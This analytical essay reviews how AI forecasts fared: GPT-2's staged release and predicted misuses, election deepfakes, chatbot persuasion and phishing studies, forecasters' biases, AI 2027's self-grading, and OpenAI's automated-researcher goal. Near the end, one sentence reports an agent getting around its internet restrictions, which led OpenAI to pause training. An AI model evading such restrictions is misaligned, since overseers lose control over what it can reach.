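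Students with the personalized order scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without computers. The gain was 0.22 SD for beginners and close to zero for students who already knew some Python. Everyone had the chatbot, so these figures measure only the benefit of choosing problems well.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but The Hechinger Report says students with the personalized order spent about an hour practising in each module, compared with half an hour or less for the others. Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to this greater engagement, but acknowledge that their analysis can't prove it because they did not randomly assign how long students worked.

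Another possible explanation is that the algorithm set harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue against this, citing a pilot study in which harder problems did not clearly improve exam scores overall. But that analysis included only 28 students, so it is weak evidence.

Chung and colleagues say that 0.15 SD is equivalent to as much as six to nine months of schooling. They get this figure by dividing 0.15 by the 0.20 to 0.30 SD that students in high-performing school systems typically gain in a year. But those yearly gains are for general schooling, and a student who isn't taking a programming course may learn no Python in a year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

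The team posted the study as a draft in March 2026, before peer review. The researchers analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, leaving out those who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or were not comparable with the rest. They found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. A bigger concern is that these students had much more reason to persist than a seventh-grader in a remedial math session. They had volunteered for an optional course with a certificate they could use in college applications, and many already knew how to program.

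Ken Koedinger, a Carnegie Mellon professor who helped pioneer tutoring software before language models, is experimenting with AI that alerts a remote human tutor when a student starts to lose interest, so that the tutor can try to motivate the student. Koedinger told The Hechinger Report that his team was "having more success", but the article gives no figures.

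## The predicted misuses: fake news, impersonation and spam

OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement of February 2019 also listed harmful uses. OpenAI imagined that people would use language models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, produce abusive or faked social-media posts, and send spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Like the list of beneficial uses, this one had no dates or numbers, though OpenAI did add that such technology was making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper to produce. But propaganda, like an AI tutor, can affect only people who pay attention to it. The cost did fall, but that would increase the harm only if cost had been holding propagandists and swindlers back.

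### How OpenAI released GPT-2

At first OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but it expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the risks.

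In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what people did with each. It released a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, reports that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had chosen which samples to show, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects what a person can do with GPT-2 more than what GPT-2 can do alone. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, also announced a replica and said he would release it in deliberate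 defiance.

When the full model came out, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* said the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had not found anyone doing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but had not shown that any had done so. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so delaying the release further would have achieved little.

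The lack of evidence was only mildly reassuring, because machine-written text is hard to identify. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. If 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will catch 95 of them but also wrongly flag 495 human-written articles, so about five in six of the articles it flags will be human-written. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

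This record also doesn't show whether the caution prevented misuse or was unnecessary. OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2, because the model usually needed several tries to produce a good page and people who wanted to misuse it had the smaller versions from the start. In November OpenAI added that misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent, and that forecast has held up better.

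### The 2024 elections

Models were far more capable by 2024, when many people expected them to disrupt elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton tested this expectation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

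For each of the other 39, four of which were financial scams, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The News Literacy Project recorded false claims about the American election and found that "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly cut or slowed-down videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content.

The most famous case was a phone call in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. An impersonator could have recorded the same message, and nobody knows whether the call stopped anyone from voting. PolitiFact also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive the two big false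 stories of the campaign's last weeks, about pet-eating and hurricane relief. Another researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes did seem to increase hostility between the parties, which would be hard to detect in the vote count.

This is decent evidence about deepfakes but much weaker evidence about fake text, which is what OpenAI had warned of. The database contains only cases that somebody noticed, and a machine-written article is less likely to be noticed than a fake recording of a president because it can pass for an ordinary article. Kapoor and Narayanan were also checking their own forecast that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, although they give enough detail for others to check it.

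### Supply and demand for false stories

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), before the 2024 elections, that the fears were overblown. They point out that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. Most readers of false stories belong to a small group of active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, who can already find as much as they want. Attention is also limited, so new false articles mostly compete with old ones for the same readers.

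They also doubt that better or more personal fakes would change much. AI can improve reliable news too, and people see so much more of it that the appeal of false content would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to outweigh the improvement. Getting a personalized message to the right person costs more than writing it, and tailored political advertising has small effects.

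The 2024 elections went much as this argument would predict. Two of the three researchers, Simon and Altay, later concluded in *Don't Panic Yet* that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. But the result could have had other causes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) finds that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. If those risks were the main restraint, that restraint could weaken. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that most state laws on political deepfakes only require people to disclose the use of AI. The November 2026 midterms will be another test.

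Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. They also set aside the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then mislead them, calling it speculative. Their point about demand applies less well here, because someone who would never look for a false article might still answer a friendly message.

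### Persuasion in experiments

Researchers have since measured how well chatbots persuade people in conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 10,400 people. In the first, a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for a pro-immigration policy by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. Just over half of each effect remained after five weeks. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether or not it said it was an AI. In the second experiment, a newer model was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

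*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (March 2026) tested seven recent models on two issues and found that they shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers arranged nearly 19,000 text conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind, mostly about British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

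| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had helped to choose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After further coaching, which included practice against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. AI also raised more money. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and one with a professional canvasser by 7 pence. (The canvassers had to type, which may not suit people who usually persuade by talking.)

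The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were giving false information. This is worrying for elections because a propagandist would not need true arguments.

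When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months after the first.

The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid, and the typical political chat lasted 14 minutes. A campaign has to find people who will talk that long without being paid. If one voter in a hundred had such a conversation, the average shift across the electorate would be about 0.13 points on the 100-point scale, which measures agreement with a policy rather than votes, and about 0.02 points some months later. A campaign that reached undecided voters just before a very close election might still benefit, but no experiment has shown this.

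Chen and colleagues, who tried to include the cost of reaching people, estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional campaigns were much easier to expand. This could change as more people talk to chatbots about politics without a campaign recruiting them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Laboratory studies have therefore confirmed OpenAI's forecast about what the models are able to do, but it is still uncertain how many people such operations reach.

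### Phishing and fraud

Fraud depends less on mass attention than a campaign to sway an election, which has to persuade many people and keep them persuaded until they vote. A swindler can profit if one person in several thousand responds, and keeps the money even if the victim realizes the truth an hour later.

Criminals have taken up language models. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimate that by April 2025 AI wrote at least 51% of the spam in their data, but only about 14% of the business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Wei Hao, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to remove typing and grammar mistakes, not to change their strategy. The figures don't show whether there are more malicious emails or whether more people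 fall for them.

AI can make phishing more effective by tailoring the message. In an experiment with 7,700 people, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that emails personalized by a model got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The gain was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic version, so it came from the tailoring rather than better prose. Personalization evidently helps phishing, though it may do little for political advertising, and the study found that it cost very little. Most people who click don't lose money, however, so losses could increase much less than clicks.

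The first official figures on losses cover 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) compiles complaints about internet crime from the American public, with total losses of more than $20 billion that year. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, this was the first edition to count complaints involving AI separately. The report lists 22,364 complaints that referred to AI (about 2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (about 4% of all losses). The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

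iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses and that the FBI thinks its AI count may be too low. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a well-written email gives them little reason to suspect it. The count might also include cases where a swindler merely claimed to be selling an AI product. Because there is no figure for 2024, nobody can yet use these records to measure growth.

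Multiplying the figures would also be misleading. The FBI puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion, and 14% of that is $420 million. But criminals would have sent many of the AI-written emails anyway, and those emails may succeed more or less often than the rest.

### How the four predictions turned out

| Misuse predicted in 2019 | Use | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Real, but the amount of text is unknown | No measured effect on the 2024 results | Overestimate so far, at least for elections |
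| Impersonation | Established, often with cloned voices and faces | Some fraud losses, of uncertain size | Right about the harm, though text is only part of it |
| Abusive or faked social-media posts | AI writes a growing share of posts; the abusive share is unknown | Unknown | No verdict possible |
| Spam and phishing | About half of spam by April 2025 | More clicks in an experiment; added losses unknown | Right about use, about six years after the warning |

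OpenAI's warning about spam and phishing was early but not wrong, and it did not say when the misuse would happen. The same is broadly true of impersonation. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents among the methods the FBI describes. Much of this impersonation depends on models that generate sound and images, so GPT-2's successors account for only part of it.

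The conclusion about fake news is less certain than the one about spam, because it is based mainly on one year of elections, before the most persuasive models existed, and on content that people managed to identify as fake.

The evidence on social-media posts is too thin even for that. AI companies publish reports on accounts they closed for running influence operations, but these can cover only what the companies catch on their own products. A count of machine-written posts would not be enough either, since it would include sincere opinions that people used a chatbot to tidy up. To judge the prediction, researchers would need to know which posts were abusive or fake, how many people saw them, and what those people would have seen instead.

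## Why forecasters err, and how to test a current claim

OpenAI's 2019 warnings about GPT-2 came without dates or numbers, so people can still argue about whether they were right. Several causes of error, including vague wording, come from the forecasters and have little to do with the technology. They affect sceptics as much as enthusiasts.

### Vague claims and missing feedback

*2025 in AI predictions*, a graded collection, includes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The grader called it mostly false but difficult to evaluate, because AI's abilities are uneven. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famously hard mathematical problems, that year. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company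 would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in proof-checking software as competently as he could. He was also wrong. Musk's forecast was judged less harshly than the other two, mostly because he never said what would count as success.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any one of them is unlikely. Forecasters can also make a vague term checkable by naming a judge. In its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Those forecasts can be checked, although strictly they are about Bostrom's opinion rather than AGI itself.

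Forecasters also have reputations to protect. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, dating back to the 1950s. In 34 of them, the date was 16 to 25 years away. A common explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

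Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and five people appeared in both groups. Armstrong then compared the predictions again by the type of person who made them:

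| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people whose work depended most on AGI were the most likely to predict it was a convenient number of years away. This fits the explanation about reputations, but people who think AGI is achievable are also more likely to choose it as a career. Armstrong also calls the data incredibly sparse.

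A lack of feedback is probably a better explanation for poor long-range forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may have retired by then. (Steinhardt's forecasts of test scores, which he could check every year, were much better.)

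Commercial incentives are easier to see. Khan, Altman and Amodei run organizations that benefit if people believe their forecasts. But sceptics have interests too. When Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3 in 2020, Marcus was running an AI company and the two had written a book on building AI that people can trust. An interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a prediction would seem as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury.

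### Memory and overconfidence

People remember striking successes and forget the forecasts around them. Astral Codex Ten wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay that "he got it all right", then immediately took this back and listed some misses, including his prediction that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, which it did in late 2022. In the fuller grading described earlier, just over half of his checkable predictions were right.

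In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson defends his failure to foresee the recent advances by saying that hardly anyone predicted how neural networks would improve after about 2012, and that the few who did, notably Ray Kurzweil, also made many other confident predictions. If a thousand people each make a bold guess with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right by luck, and journalists will interview those ten. The only real protection against mistaking luck for skill is to look at everything a forecaster has predicted.

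In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini observes that people can also find it hard to remember their own views of what was impossible just a few years ago. He therefore asked his readers to write down 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030, each with a 90% confidence interval, meaning a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) could show before any results were in that the readers were overconfident. One question asked what percentage of human participants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Readers gave ranges they claimed to be 90% sure of, but the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be. For example, if three people answer 20–40%, 50–70% and 80–95%, at least two of them must be wrong. Anyone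 who was unsure could have answered 0–100%. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, and he thinks it affects people who expect mass unemployment as well as those who call language models a fad.

His own range is extremely wide. Willison, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, quotes him as saying he wouldn't be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. A school or an investor can't do much with such a wide range, but it is more honest than a vague claim, and anyone can score it once he puts probabilities on the two outcomes.

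### What sceptics got wrong

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, tested GPT-3 by giving it the beginnings of short stories about everyday life. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran the experiments. They published six failures:

| Type of reasoning | Situation | GPT-3's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | A thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it | The person dies |
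| Physical | A dining table is wider than the doorway | Cut the door in half with a table saw |
| Social | A lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean | Wear the bathing suit to court |
| Tracking objects | Someone left clothes at the dry cleaner's: where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" |
| Psychological | Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top, because he has one | Penny adds that he will get a top, and Janet says she will get him one |
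| Staying on the subject | Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | A man founds a cremation association |

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more", and that it was only a bit better than GPT-2 despite being trained on a hundred times more data. Their six examples were real failures, but they can't show how often GPT-3 failed. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on *AI Dungeon*, which ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered sensibly without recording how many.

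The failures did not last. A 2022 blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, describes asking an updated GPT-3 about a nonsensical link between Donald Trump's tweets and distant events. GPT-3 now gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation. OpenAI might have been correcting embarrassing answers one at a time, as the post's title suggests, but that could not explain the improvement on large tests such as HellaSwag, the one about sensible endings, where GPT-4 got nearly full marks.

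In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus later agreed that many individual mistakes had been fixed, but said GPT still struggled with easy word problems because it lacked a model of how the world works. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* had identified the weak point in his reasoning. Marcus took ridiculous mistakes as proof that a specific skill was missing, so he expected models to keep making such mistakes until somebody added it. Yet he also agreed that each generation solved more of the problems than the last, which is what one would expect if the skill came in degrees.

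Their point about wording has held up much better. GPT-3 correctly called the juice mixture safe when they rewrote the question as a multiple-choice problem, but they objected that this did not make it dependable, because nobody could know in advance which wording would work. The medical trial found the same weakness in models from 2024.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a much bolder prediction in 2022. He argued in *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that text contains too little information about the physical world. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, but he believed that no text explains this. He said that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

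Anyone can put LeCun's question to a current chatbot, which will normally answer that the object moves with the table. This is limited evidence against his claim, because a newer model may have read the podcast's transcript, which explains the answer, and many current models also learn from images. GPT-3.5 is a fairer test because it was trained on text. It scored 85.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing would score 25%. Text evidently teaches a good deal about everyday events, so LeCun was wrong about this kind of knowledge, though he deserves credit for giving such a clear example.

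LeCun's later claims are harder to check. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he accepts that language models work well for coding and mathematics, but says that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI and that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Yet an agent that fixes a program has to predict, at least in some sense, what its changes will do. LeCun presumably means physical actions, and a fair test would require specifying which ones.

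### Two lessons from the same record

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews argues for giving much more weight to people who took AI and its dangers seriously more than a decade ago. He points to Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who made very accurate predictions for 2025 at the end of 2024. He also points to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted very rapid progress and, according to a retrospective he cites, got most things right. In the tournaments and surveys described earlier, experts also repeatedly underestimated models' test scores.

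This is decent evidence, because these people published their forecasts in advance. But Matthews acknowledges that they disagree a great deal with each other, so the advice to listen to them doesn't provide a specific forecast. Cotra herself has moved her date for human-level AI by more than a decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI's use and effects lag far behind its abilities because people, firms and institutions change slowly. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings around them, which took decades. The best recent evidence is that programmers write much more code with AI but release only a little more software. Low engagement limited AI tutors in much the same way.

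People who expect fast progress can reply that some uses spread very quickly. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun recalls that almost every speech recognizer on mobile phones was using a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing the benefit. He is sceptical about language models, but not about how fast people adopt things that work. Revenue grew much faster in 2025 than the AI Digest's respondents expected, and it is an even better example because it shows what customers will pay for.

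Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is consistent with both examples. Phone makers replaced one part of a product with a better one, and people who dictated messages didn't have to change their habits, whereas students have to do something new to use a tutor. Revenue shows that customers are adopting a tool, but they can pay for it long before it raises their output, or even if it never does.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which step matters. I would trust the fast forecasters more on ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor more on effects that depend on many people changing what they do. The two sides do conflict over whether AI can do the adapting itself, and nothing that has happened so far settles that question. The lag might shrink a great deal if agents could review the code, redesign the workflow and identify which students have stopped trying, but it won't if people still have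 to check and approve everything.

### How the AI 2027 authors graded themselves

Most forecasters wait for others to find their mistakes. The authors of *AI 2027* published a spreadsheet of their predictions and outcomes in early 2026, before the main events of their scenario were due. Some of the results for 2025:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
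| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For each number it checked in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI Futures Project estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. The overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's, and the group used that figure to revise the dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had the takeoff, meaning the run from fully automated coding to superintelligence, lasting from the start to the end of 2027, or about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI Futures Project moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

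They also reported that their original graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected version of the forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published one. They admitted that they had overestimated uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

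The 65% figure, however, depends on how they average. They averaged by category and prefer that figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which is a reasonable argument. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. At 84%, the takeoff would run from about May 2027 to July 2028 before any further adjustment, so the choice of average moves its end by a year.

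An average can also hide opposite results. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that the 80% score for money combined revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, with valuation, which was behind. The low score for uplift came mostly from a lower estimate of its starting level, not from slow growth since then. AI Futures Project told a reader that it wished it had better estimates of uplift.

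The grading of the story itself is less rigorous. The authors graded their own work, mostly with comments such as "this seems correct", and one of the predictions had already come true when they published it. A reader objected that they put the leader's advantage at up to two months without naming the leader. Another reader, commenting on the version AI Futures Project posted to the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (reliably pursues the goals its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

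The end of 2026 will be a harder test. By then, the scenario has the leading company at $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. The revenue figure may already be too low, since Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was near $70 billion. The authors' model also implies an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview early in the year was about four hours, so reaching 120 by December would take nearly five doublings.

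### A procedure for checking a claim

These lessons suggest six things to do with a new forecast:

1. Find the exact claim. If it is too vague to check, write down the nearest version that isn't. Armstrong and Sotala warn against quietly weakening a claim one likes or exaggerating one that one dislikes.
2. Decide whether it concerns ability, dependable work, take-up or effect.
3. Ask what somebody has measured, and who did the measuring.
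4. Compare the claim with a simple trend, which most individual forecasters fail to beat.
5. Look for data on use, including how often people have to step in.
6. Say in advance what would show the claim to be wrong.

OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good case to test because it has a date and much may depend on it. OpenAI restated the goal in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and said it had reached an earlier one, an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

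A goal is not quite a forecast, since a company can sincerely aim for something it expects to miss. "Researcher" could also mean anything from a better intern to a system that chooses its own questions. The goal can be restated as two checkable forecasts, neither in OpenAI's wording. The modest version is that by 31 March 2028 an OpenAI system will usually complete, without help, well-defined AI research tasks that would take a skilled person two weeks. The strict version is that by the same date it will have taken at least ten projects from an open question to a written result without help, each of which would take a skilled researcher three months, and that outside experts will accept at least half of the results.

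Both versions cover dependable work but not whether AI progress will speed up, which is the reason people care about the goal. Anthropic's technical staff reported in a survey that AI roughly doubled their coding speed, but AI Futures Project thinks AI research as a whole speeds up much less, because experiments have to wait for computing power. If a project is half coding and half waiting, doubling the coding speed makes the whole project only a third faster.

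OpenAI itself took the measurements behind the intern claim. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, which is far from working alone for two weeks. Outside evidence is scarce. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that judgement is a bigger obstacle than coding.

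Some sceptics think this obstacle is permanent. *My AI Predictions for 2027* argues that recent gains have all come from better "shallow thinking", and that brilliant ideas need unconscious connections that language models are terrible at making. Mathematics offers a partial test of this claim. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that software can check. If mathematicians find original ideas in them, the argument will look much weaker. AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker, so success there may come later.

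The obvious trend to use is METR's time horizon. METR's 2025 study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent figure at about four. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's horizons in early 2026 and allowing two years, with 40-hour working weeks:

| Horizon in early 2026 | March 2028, doubling every 7 months | March 2028, doubling every 4 months |
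|---|---|---|
| 16 hours or more, at 50% success | About 4 weeks | About 6 months |
| 4 hours, at 80% success | About 1 week | About 6 weeks |

These figures are for tidy test tasks. Naam found that such estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI's own work, which would cut the six weeks to about one day. Specialists' speed might explain a factor of ten in that gap, in which case the figure is about two weeks. The faster trend therefore only just supports the modest version, and the strict one looks doubtful even if the trend continues. The trend may not continue. The Press Trust of India reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its top models after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

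Data on use should be unusually good evidence here, because OpenAI builds the system and employs the people who would use it, so adoption doesn't depend on persuading an outside institution such as a school district. Anthropic has published one such measure for its own staff, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That is remarkably fast, but people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. METR's first trial showed that people who like a tool can misjudge what it does for them. More useful figures would be the share of long tasks that agents finish without help and the share of their results that researchers keep.

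The modest version will be wrong if people still have to step in on most two-week tasks in March 2028. It would be much less likely if they still have to step in on most one-day tasks in mid-2027. The strict version will be wrong if there are fewer than ten such projects or if outside experts reject most of the results, and unproven if OpenAI doesn't let them examine the results. On present evidence, probabilities of about 50% for the modest version and 10% for the strict one seem reasonable. Both are rough judgements, but anyone with access to the results can calculate their Brier scores in April 2028.
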